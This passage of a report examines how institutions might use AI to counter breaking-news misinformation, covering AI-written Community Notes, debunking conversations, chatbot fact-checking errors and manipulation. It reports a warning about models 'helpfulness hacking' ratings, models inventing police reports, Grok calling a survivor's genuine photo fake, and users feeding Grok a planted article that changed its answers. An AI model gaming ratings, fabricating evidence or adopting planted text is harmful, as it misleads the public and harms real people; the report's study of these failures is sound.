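An institution could also supply facts for other people's notes. Purnell counted more than 3,500 citations of US statistical agencies in notes that disputed factual claims, and AI writers cited those agencies at a higher rate than humans did. When users ask for a note, they can suggest posts on X as evidence, and X's system passes the most frequent suggestions to one of its writing models. If a ministry posts its rebuttal on X and enough users suggest it, the ministry's facts might therefore appear in a note under the false post. None of these studies tested whether this makes a note appear sooner.

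### What a "helpful" rating leaves out

Contributors can rate a false note as helpful if it is clear, calm and well sourced. Requiring agreement between people with different politics guards against partisan notes, but people on both sides can believe the same false claim. For example, if a water company wrongly announced that its water was safe, raters of every political view might approve an AI note that cited the announcement.

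The ratings in the two comparisons give little evidence that AI notes contain fewer errors than human notes. In Li and Bakker's study, 24.0% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes tagged them as incorrect, compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Purnell's data, the figures were 31.9% and 31.6%. However, Li and Bakker found that raters more often praised the sources in AI notes and less often called the notes argumentative or biased.

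Li and Bakker used published reliability ratings to compare the websites cited by the AI system and human writers, and the AI system's sources scored slightly higher. But the ratings covered only 57.9% of the AI system's links and 38.4% of the human writers' links. They also apply to whole websites, so they don't measure whether a particular note is accurate, and a model can misread a reliable article.

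Experts have checked some notes directly. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found 97% entirely accurate. These findings are good evidence that the rating system can select accurate notes on a subject with well-established facts. They are weaker evidence about today's notes, because X did not allow AI to write notes until 2025, and weaker still about notes on events only a few hours old.

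Training AI systems to win ratings could also weaken the link between ratings and accuracy. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which models built to maximise helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are not accurate. Three of them, Brad Miller, Jay Baxter and Keith Coleman, later helped build X's AI writer. It uses one model trained on what people previously found helpful and another that filters out notes raters are unlikely to approve.

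The June figures neither confirm nor rule out the risk described in the warning. In a better test, experts would wait until the facts had settled, then check a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote each one. The sample should include notes that never went public, because a ministry choosing a drafting tool needs to know how often the tool's drafts are wrong before anyone filters them.

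A draft can do harm even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). A ministry should keep its AI drafts where outsiders can't see them, because a screenshot of an unchecked draft would look like an official statement.

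### When people revise the draft

X has also tried combining AI drafts with human advice through "collaborative notes", introduced in February 2026. An experienced contributor flags a post and an AI model drafts a note. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the model may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions the system had produced by early May, on 10,600 posts.

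The model was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context. Raters generally found the notes more helpful after revision, though not at every step. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim improved the notes most, particularly when they came from more active contributors. The analysis of what drove improvement used only 285 revisions, so the ranking of kinds of advice is uncertain. Still, an official with ten minutes to review an AI draft would do well to check its main claim first and its wording last.

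Despite these improvements, collaborative notes went public less often than notes by AI alone or by people alone, and took longer to reach a verdict. These results don't show that human advice made the drafts worse, because most collaborative notes were on posts that had attracted no other notes, and may have dealt with harder claims or posts that fewer people saw. De and colleagues identify a shortage of raters as a major obstacle.

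An institution has a simpler task because it doesn't need a crowd to agree. The water company's senior engineer could correct the draft once and approve it, as long as she has seen the test results and has time to read every sentence.

### Conversations after two shootings

The note studies measured what raters thought of the notes, but not whether the notes changed readers' beliefs. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) measured changes in belief directly, using AI conversations. Earlier experiments had found that such conversations could reduce belief in old conspiracy theories, for which a model can draw on decades of published evidence. The researchers tested whether they would also work within days of a shocking event.

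The first experiment took place three to eleven days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week, half of Americans had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. The second experiment took place six to eight days after the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when somewhat more information was available.

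The experiments involved 472 and 1,042 American adults who suspected a conspiracy. Each described a theory in their own words and rated how strongly they believed it, from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a language model that tried to change their minds. Others read a fixed list of the known facts, and a third group talked to the model about something unrelated. Everyone then rated their belief in the theory again.

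The table shows how much the debunking conversation changed each rating, in points, compared with the other two conditions.

| Rating | Trump, against unrelated chat | Trump, against fact sheet | Kirk, against unrelated chat | Kirk, against fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the person's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2 (not significant) | −7.5 | −5.9 |
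| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | +5.1 | +2.2 (not significant) |

In the Trump experiment, the debunking conversation reduced belief in the person's own theory by *d* = 0.38 compared with the unrelated chat and 0.32 compared with the fact sheet. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. The standard deviation here was about 18 points, so a difference of seven points gives 0.38. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person after the debunking conversation would believe the theory less strongly than about 65% of people did after the unrelated chat, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

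This is a modest change. Average belief across the conspiracy questions was about 64 in both experiments before the conversations, so a fall of seven points would leave the typical participant still leaning towards a conspiracy. Earlier conversations about older theories produced effects of 0.79 and 1.15, at least twice as large, though the studies also differed in other ways.

The fact sheet did even less, reducing belief in the person's own theory by only about one point compared with the unrelated chat. A ministry's usual statement resembles the fact sheet more than the conversation, so this result is discouraging for officials who plan only to publish a list of facts. But the fact sheet did not respond to each person's theory, and an official correction can at least answer the most common one.

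People can give up part of a conspiracy theory without becoming much more willing to believe officials. The results for trust in the official explanation matter more to governments than to most researchers. In the Trump experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on that trust, perhaps because no clear official explanation existed yet. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation increased trust compared with the unrelated chat, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did.

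### What the AI said when facts were scarce

Costello and colleagues also classified the model's sentences by persuasive strategy. The share using facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower in the Trump conversations than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. The model more often urged caution while little was known, asked people what evidence would change their minds, or directed them to credible sources. In the Kirk conversations, with more facts available, its approach was closer to that used for older theories.

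An official can use the same approach in the first hours. The water company cannot prove at half past nine that nobody poisoned the supply, but it can point out that brown water is not evidence of poison and say which tests would settle the question. The model did something similar when it distinguished a lack of full information from evidence of a cover-up. But the experiment tested this three days after an event, so it can't show how well the approach works after two hours, when people are deciding whether to drink the water or join a crowd.

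Participants in both experiments later answered questions about another event, which gives some indication of whether the conversations had made them more careful in general. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth. But among 872 people who returned from the Kirk experiment after a shooting at a church in Michigan, those who had received the debunking conversation did not differ significantly from the others in their conspiracy beliefs about that attack. They did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, though this difference was only just significant.

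The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight, because the researchers registered its analysis in advance. The second assassination attempt on Trump also resembled the first, so people could have applied what they learned about one to the other. A government shouldn't count on a successful conversation about one rumour to protect people against an unrelated one later.

### One tailored reply

Holding a conversation with every worried resident would be difficult even with AI, because each resident has to take part. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether the conversation was necessary. Two experiments with 2,193 American adults changed one feature of the AI conversations at a time to find out which features mattered.

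The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, asked the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, or roughly halved the length of its replies. It weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. In the second experiment, a single tailored message also worked in place of a conversation.

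This result is the most useful one for institutions because it suggests that AI works mainly by finding relevant evidence quickly. Costello and colleagues think people might do about as well if they had comparable evidence. In a new emergency, an institution often has better evidence than an AI system, so the water company's engineer might be more persuasive than an AI system with no information about the burst main.

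Each participant had first described a conspiracy theory and explained why they believed it, and the AI's single message answered those reasons. That may be why one message could work here when the fixed fact sheet did so little after the shootings. These were separate experiments on different theories, so the comparison is a reason to test tailored replies but doesn't prove that they work better than fact sheets in an emergency.

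A government chatbot could collect people's reasons in the same way, by asking why they believe a rumour before it replies. Malaysia's Aifa already takes questions from individuals. For a public statement, the water company could read the replies under the false post and address the most common reasons people give. If many residents say they saw a tanker beside the reservoir, the company should explain why it was there.

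Tailored persuasion can also work for false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead, and a corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs the model had created. An institution should therefore give the model that instruction and also supply the accurate information.

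### Putting a government's name on the reply

Participants in these experiments had agreed to read what the AI wrote, whereas people who come across a ministry's correction online can scroll past it. The AI also didn't speak for a government in the shooting experiments or *Just the Facts*, so the results don't show how people would respond to the same words from a health agency or a police force.

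People changed their minds even after learning that the AI intended to persuade them, so a ministry may not need to hide its purpose. Costello and colleagues also cite research in which AI-written evidence worked when participants believed that a human expert had written it. But an expert with no stake in the answer is weak evidence for how people would respond to a water company accused of poisoning its customers. The earlier experiment with the European Commission's name suggests that naming the institution could make little difference on average but still weaken a correction among people who distrust it.

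The company could test this cheaply during a minor incident. When residents wrote to ask about brown water, it would give everyone the same approved facts and safety advice. A random half would receive the standard statement, and the other half would receive a reply that an AI system had adapted to their question and an engineer had checked. Within each half, some replies would carry only the company's name, and others would also name a university laboratory that had done its own tests and agreed to the wording. The company would ask residents that day and again a month later what they believed about the water and whether they would trust its next notice. It should also record how long the engineer spent checking each adapted reply, since a more persuasive answer that waits three hours for approval may reach residents after they have drunk the water.

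## AI errors in breaking news

A persuasive correction does harm if it is wrong. An official with two hours to respond may need to check a claim that is only minutes old, and AI systems make mistakes even about claims that people have already checked. Researchers have tested the verdicts of chatbots and automated fact-checkers, but not official corrections written with these tools. The results therefore show how accurate a tool might be before an official reviews its output.

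### Why the first hours are hardest

In the first half hour of the poisoned-water rumour, an AI checker would have little reliable evidence. Early reports might conflict, with one quoting a nurse who had heard about poisoning and another quoting a plumber who blamed old pipes. The right verdict would be "unverifiable", but an AI system may treat the lack of reliable reports of poisoning as proof that there was none, even though a real poisoning could easily go unreported that early.

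Eldifrawi and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested their fact-checker on a dataset called CoverBench. Three language models all rejected 138 claims labelled true. For 42 of these, most or all of the models chose the dataset's own evidence over Google search results. The researchers examined these 42 claims and 21 others that the models had wrongly accepted. All 63 concerned a particular person or company, and no public information could settle them.

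A model may also invent the missing evidence. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on about 20,000 Chinese claims from 2017 to 2024. Police had investigated one claim, that a butcher in Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, and found no such case. A model answered that the claim was "not a rumor" and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. Invented facts were the most common flaw, accounting for 1,703 of the 4,891 flawed explanations. A ministry in another city might not recognize a made-up police report as quickly as Jilin's police would.

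*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to breaking news. An AI model wrote its 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, and people then checked them. Models had to label each claim real, fake or ambiguous using only evidence published by a certain date. GPT-5.2's answers matched the final verdict 48% of the time with evidence from at least three days before the headline, 76% with evidence up to the day of the headline, and 77% with evidence from three days later.

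The 48% largely reflects guesswork, because most of the events had not happened yet. Xu and colleagues also scored the models against what a person could have concluded from the same evidence. By this standard, GPT-5.2 scored 81% on the earliest evidence, while Llama 3.3 70B, which kept giving firm verdicts, scored 24%. But "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims at that stage, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have beaten all 18 models. A useful checker also has to recognise the few claims it can already settle.

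The test moves in steps of several days, so it can't show how accuracy changes between the first hour and the second. Telling a system what time it is may not help. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which used 1,913 Japanese claims, found that only some systems responded when told to judge a claim as of a given date.

### Fact-checks that already exist

AI systems do much better when someone has already done the checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, November 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The models rated claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had checked between 2007 and 2024. They could choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "Not enough information".

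In one condition, the models received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, though some could search the web. In the other, they also received curated evidence in the form of summaries of the six PolitiFact articles that seemed most relevant. The table shows how often some of the models chose PolitiFact's label for 6,137 claims.

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
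| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31% | 85% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 92% |

Without search or summaries, GPT-4o did worse than a program that always answered "False", which would have been right 31% of the time. The scoring counted confusing "False" with "Pants on Fire" as an error, though the difference would hardly matter to a ministry.

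The main measure in the study was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the model's uses of the label that were right) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that received it):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Reasoning models scored only 0.06 higher on average than comparable standard models. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models, which rarely cited web pages. The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233%.

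That gain overstates what curated evidence can do in an emergency. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time the six summaries included the one for the claim under test. The models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its verdict. Web search often gave them the same help. Without the summaries, GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

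The test by DeVerna and colleagues therefore measures how well a model can apply an existing fact-check, which is useful when an old rumour returns. They did not test breaking news, and they warn that accuracy there may be worse.

*@Grok Is This True?* reports that, for a sample of 100 posts on X in 2025, Grok's replies agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and those of Perplexity, another AI system, 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Grok's replies often omit the evidence, which may make them harder for an official to judge than another person's work. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers in early 2026 named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

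### Full Fact's 39 errors

Starting in February 2026, reporters at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on claims they were checking. They wrote a neutral question about a claim and put it to the chatbots just before publishing their article, then again afterwards. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro).

In the first five months, Full Fact logged 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It does not say how many questions were asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Some entries cover several models that made the same mistake, so the models gave more than 39 wrong answers. Full Fact had also chosen which claims to check, and these were probably harder than most questions people ask.

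The log is more useful for showing where the chatbots went wrong. Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. Most of the models accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added a street name and the date an Israeli news outlet had supposedly first posted it. An official might mistake such detail for careful checking.

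Most of these errors would have led an institution to accept a false claim, but a few would have led it to deny a true one. The political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales, but Grok claimed it had not. Earlier, Grok wrongly said that the Metropolitan Police's own video of a crowd in London showed a protest in 2020.

Publishing the facts often corrected the chatbots. After Full Fact's article on the Ryanair picture appeared, every model that had got it wrong gave the right answer. But two Gemini models still described a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real after Full Fact had debunked it. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the false claim that he was not the mayor. A ministry that publishes its evidence early can therefore improve chatbots' answers, though some may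 stay wrong.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. The second objection matters because a system that can't open a video may guess from the text around it. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when articles debunking the claims were already online, so the test can't show how Gemini would have answered before those articles appeared.

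### Tests of newer models

In mid-July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories that had spread since December 2025 and served the interests of Russia, China or Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise.

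This is better than some earlier results, but differences in the questions and scoring make it impossible to measure progress. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating false news claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports just over 28% for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, in January 2026, but that round used only ten claims.

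Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a later report, scored leading chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the sensitive questions, but the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. Most of this concerned standing facts rather than events still unfolding.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on breaking news. These models may well read pictures and search the web better than the ones Full Fact tested, but better search can't find facts that nobody has published. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack that found AI tools give more inaccurate information when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which is usually the case just after an attack.

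The NPR and NewsGuard tests also used only false claims. A chatbot that answered "false" to every question would have scored perfectly, so the results can't show how often a chatbot rejects true claims. Institutions need to know how often that happens before they use a chatbot to draft denials.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

On 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun away from one of the attackers, and a video of the struggle spread widely. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described the genuine video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park, and suggested it might be staged. Grok also misidentified a picture of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage, and another scene from the attack as footage of a cyclone. It withdrew the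 cyclone claim only after a user challenged it.

Another error harmed a survivor. People shared a genuine photograph of him with blood on his face and falsely called him a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim. Grok labelled the photograph "staged" or "fake", and users shared its answer to support the accusation. Some also shared an AI-generated picture of someone applying red paint to his face.

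These individual cases don't give an error rate for Grok. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed some manipulated material in the 2026 Middle East conflict but correctly identified other posts and cited professional fact-checkers. Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts. It strongly advises against trusting a single verdict on fast-moving news or pictures of conflict, but officials answering a rumour have to act on single verdicts.

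If the police had repeated Grok's verdict on the photograph, the damage would have been much greater. Many people know that chatbots make mistakes, but they would have assumed that police had spoken to the man or checked hospital records. Newspapers would have reported that police considered him a fraud, and his harassers could have quoted an official source. Other victims might have been less willing to come forward as witnesses. Chatbots that search the web might also have cited the police statement as independent support for the original mistake. Once the truth came out, people would have had reason to doubt the next police denial.

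### Four false denials in 200 claims

A tool that seems accurate can still produce false denials regularly. Suppose a ministry's monitoring software flags 200 claims in a month, of which 40 are true and 160 false. The ministry's AI checker wrongly rejects 10% of the true claims. If the ministry publishes every rejection, then

false denials = claims × share that are true × share of true claims rejected
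= 200 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 4

Suppose the checker also correctly rejects 90% of the false claims, or 144 of them. It would then issue 148 "false" verdicts, including four on claims that were true. The ministry could truthfully describe these verdicts as 97% accurate while denying something true about once a week.

The result depends heavily on the share of flagged claims that are true. In Wack and Warren's study, Grok judged 51.4% of posts true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. The table applies the same invented error rates to 200 claims with roughly that mix.

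| | 40 claims true | 103 claims true |
|---|---|---|
| True claims wrongly rejected | 4 | 10 |
| False claims correctly rejected | 144 | 87 |
| All "false" verdicts | 148 | 97 |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are wrong | about 3% | about 10% |

The checker performs no worse in the second column, but its "false" verdicts are less reliable because more of the claims it checks are true. The verdict alone would not meet the earlier 99% threshold in either column. That threshold applies to rumours where a wrong denial would do far more harm than an early, correct denial would do good.

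The checker's average error rate also doesn't show how well it handles the most dangerous claims. It will probably err more often on claims with few public sources, which are often new or about the ministry itself. An error rate that averages 10% over a month might therefore be much higher in the first hour after an attack.

### What human review changes

If an official reviews all 148 "false" verdicts before publication and catches three of the four errors, one false denial is still published. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 37 hours, nearly a full working week for one person. This is manageable over a month, but if 20 rumours arrive together during an emergency, one reviewer can check only eight within two hours.

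The ministry could save time by first asking what evidence contradicts the claim. If the checker has only failed to find reports supporting it, the reviewer can change "false" to "unverified" in a minute. The reviewer can then spend the remaining time on claims where a mistake could endanger someone, accuse a person of lying or clear the ministry of wrongdoing.

A reviewer who reads only the AI checker's search results is likely to repeat its mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as an engineers' log or a call to a hospital. Guo and colleagues found that people checked claims faster and more accurately with a language model's help. But DeVerna and colleagues cite an experiment in which inaccurate or poorly justified fact-checks made people worse at judging headlines. For serious claims, a ministry could ask the reviewer to examine the records before seeing the AI's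 verdict. This would take longer but make the reviewer's judgment more independent.

### Evidence and the "unverified" verdict

Curated evidence has the strongest experimental support of the available safeguards, but its usefulness depends on what officials put in. A collection of the water company's past press releases won't help the checker with a new rumour about this morning's burst main unless engineers also add their log as they work. Each entry needs a time and a note of what it covers.

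Giving a model more documents can also make it less accurate. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, placing relevant evidence at different points in unrelated text. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer, and was lower when the evidence was in the middle than at the start or end. In one of the worst cases, on claims about climate change, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44% with the evidence inside a long text, compared with 83% when it saw only the claim. Newer models may handle long texts better, but a team should still give its checker the few relevant records instead of a whole archive.

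An "unverified" verdict can prevent false denials only if the checker uses it when it should. In the PolitiFact test, the models were poor at choosing "Not enough information" when the relevant summary was missing. The summary was missing for only about 3% of claims, so the test provides limited evidence on this point. Commercial chatbots may also be becoming less likely to withhold a verdict. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had updated them to decline fewer questions, which made some answers more useful but also spread more misinformation.

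An institution's software could block the model from issuing a "false" verdict unless its draft links to a record that directly contradicts the claim. A second program, or preferably a person, would then have to confirm the contradiction. If this rule moved half of the wrongly rejected true claims in the calculation above to "unverified", the number of false denials would fall from four to two. The rule would also delay some correct denials, and the ministry should measure both effects.

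### Signing and retracting a denial

None of these tests examined whether requiring a named official to sign a denial reduces errors. The practical reason to require a signature is that somebody has to ask how the institution knows, and have the authority to stop publication if the answer is weak. At the water company, the senior engineer could sign for the cause of the brown water and the head of the laboratory for the test results. A press officer who can't see either set of records shouldn't sign for both. A signature will also do little good if one person has to approve dozens of denials an hour.

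An institution that issues a false denial should correct it everywhere it appeared. In the Bondi Beach case, a user who challenged Grok could get a better answer, but the earlier answer could still circulate as a screenshot. The same can happen when an institution quietly deletes an official statement. The water company should mark the original as wrong, state what has changed and when it found out, and link to the new facts. It should also send the retraction to every broadcaster and platform that carried the denial. People can keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected, which is known as the continued influence effect, so the company should also repeat any safety warning.

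The company could also keep a public list of its retractions, with the total number of denials it has issued and how many began as AI drafts. Outsiders could then calculate an error rate, which they can't do from Full Fact's log, and see whether it is higher for denials issued within the first two hours.

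## Manipulation and political misuse

Outsiders can plant false evidence to mislead an AI checker, or forge a correction in an institution's name. Institutions can also misuse corrections, by calling a true report false or by using a rebuttal to quiet a protest.

### A website registered on the day of the attack

Someone registered a website called The Daily on the day of the Bondi Beach shooting. It carried an article, apparently written by AI, that credited a fictitious "Edward Crabtree" with disarming one of the gunmen. Ahmed al Ahmed, a 43-year-old tobacconist, was the man who took the gun. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced how the false story reached Grok, which also misread genuine pictures of the attack.

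One user asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. A second user then gave it the text of the article, and Grok changed its answer. It said that Crabtree had pinned the attacker down despite two gunshot wounds, that the prime minister had visited him and that he was in line for a bravery medal. Elsewhere it described the invented Crabtree as a 43-year-old IT professional, though 43 was Ahmed's age. It even mentioned Crabtree to someone asking about a children's book. After repeated corrections from users, Grok mostly named Ahmed but still sometimes named Crabtree.

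Anyone who looked around The Daily's site would have had doubts, because it had only one other readable article, a sham story about a climate summit, and the remaining links were dead. A checker could automatically look up registration dates and exclude sites less than a month old as evidence about breaking news. That rule would have excluded The Daily, but a forger could get around it by registering sites months ahead.

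The account in Information Age shows that Grok accepted text from users, but not that it ever found the site through its own search. An institution can defend against manipulation by users if it treats whatever the public submits as a claim to check, never as evidence. Planted pages that turn up in a search are harder to stop. Requiring two sources helps only if they got their information separately, because planted sites can copy one another.

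Curated evidence gives better protection because outsiders can't add to it. The police could find out who had taken the gun from officers and witnesses, and a checker restricted to police records would never have used The Daily. It would also miss genuine eyewitness posts, so someone would have to review those separately.

Community Notes may have a similar weakness, because X's AI writer receives the posts that users most often suggest as evidence. A coordinated group could try to promote a false source that way.

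### Forged corrections

A forger can also address the public directly under a trusted name. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how much such a name helps. In May and June 2023 they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mocked-up message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it showed either no source or the BBC News logo, web address and a link.

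The BBC's name raised the message's credibility by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It also made people more likely to stay silent and less likely to ask the sender for more information. The effect on sharing was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Responses to false messages with the BBC's name were statistically indistinguishable from responses to true messages.

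These effects are small, and the source explained at most 1% of the variation in any response. The true and false messages were hard to tell apart. One false message said the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the true version said 0.1 to 0.2°C. Few people could tell which figure was correct, or whether a laboratory result about tap water was, without looking it up.

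Vaccari and colleagues tested news rather than corrections, and chose the BBC because it was Britain's most trusted news source. A notice forged in the name of a less trusted ministry would probably gain less from that name. The finding about silence may matter more to officials, because in a private group they can't see, a member who asks where a message came from may be the only check on it.

Someone who wanted to hurt a water company's customers could copy its statement and replace the advice to drink bottled water with a claim that tap water is safe. Residents who learned of the forgery might then doubt the company's genuine notices.

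Forgeries that imitate news outlets can spread widely and resurface after a correction. In 2018 a fictional video of a nuclear war, with BBC graphics, spread so widely on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification. The same clip spread again four years later. After the Southport murders, Elon Musk, who controls X, amplified a post containing a fabricated *Daily Telegraph* headline.

If an institution published its register of numbered notices on a public web page, residents as well as software could use it to spot fakes. Software can also check a digital signature, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the signature, whereas a resident can still look up the notice's number. The institution would have to tell people about the page beforehand, which a company could perhaps do on its customers' bills. These checks prove only who issued a statement, so a false denial could still pass them.

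### Half the notes from eight accounts

AI has also concentrated the writing of Community Notes among a few contributors. Eight anonymous AI bots wrote just over half of the notes shown to the public in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, which says that power over the notes is passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

Human note writing has always been uneven too. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, found that the most prolific 1% of writers had written 36% of helpful notes since 2024, and the top 7.5% had written half. But about 40,000 accounts write at least one note in a typical month, and 7.5% of those would be 3,000 accounts. The comparison with eight is rough because the periods differ.

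New authors are also less likely to stay. Of those who started in the second half of 2023, 40% were still contributing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

When one AI system writes many notes, they can all be wrong at once, even if the average error rate is no higher than with human writers. Suppose a flood leads to 100 notes about whether a dam has failed. If 100 people write one each, with an independent 5% chance of error, about five notes will be wrong and the other 95 will contradict them. If one AI system writes all 100 from the same source, and that source has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that readers will find only wrong notes. The expected number of wrong notes is five in both cases.

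Raters may catch a mistake in an AI-written note, unless they trust the source it came from. They are less able to catch bias in how the system's owner chooses which posts to check. Someone could run a system that writes only accurate notes, but mostly about one party's posts. Raters would have good reason to approve every note, and they can't approve notes that nobody has written. Indicator reports that the AI contributors publish in languages and on topics that reflect biases in how they were set up.

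Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows people clearly value them. This is a reasonable defence of the notes people see, but it doesn't address the posts the systems leave out. Outsiders can at least count those posts using X's open data.

A government might buy the same AI fact-checking tool for all its departments. If a health ministry, a police force and a state broadcaster then all repeat the tool's mistake, journalists may think three organisations have independently confirmed the claim. A department that confirms another's denial should therefore say what evidence it examined itself.

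### When a rebuttal quiets a protest

An institution can also do harm with an accurate rebuttal. In *Wedging and Chilling*, Zhang and Gao found that an official rebuttal reduced sharing but left people's beliefs and political attitudes largely unchanged. The paper concerns a protest on Weibo in March 2019 about food safety at a school in Chengdu. A local government investigation found the main claims false, and news of this spread from about 11 a.m. on 17 March. Zhang and Gao compared posts from just before and just after that time, reasoning that a sudden change probably came from the rebuttal and not from a gradual loss of interest.

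Researchers scored each post on four ways of spreading information: reposting, naming other accounts, using hashtags and calling for attention. At the moment of the rebuttal, the average score fell by 0.062, or almost half. The fall was significant only among people whom software had classified as critical of the government.

Zhang and Gao conclude that the rebuttal divided the protesters and made critics feel isolated, so they went quiet without being persuaded. The data fit this account, but the researchers inferred isolation from the wording of posts and did not ask anyone why they had stopped posting. Comments counted after 11 a.m. also appeared under posts that carried the rebuttal, where people may have behaved differently. The study covered only one protest, and censors could have deleted some of the angriest posts.

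If the claims about the food were false, officials could fairly call the drop in sharing a success. But a rebuttal of true claims might produce the same drop, because critics could stop posting without believing the rebuttal. A government that judges its response teams by how quickly discussion declines therefore gives them a reason to rebut accurate complaints.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described it in 2019, according to the commentary *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026). Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they have more reason to believe someone who calls a genuine recording a fake.

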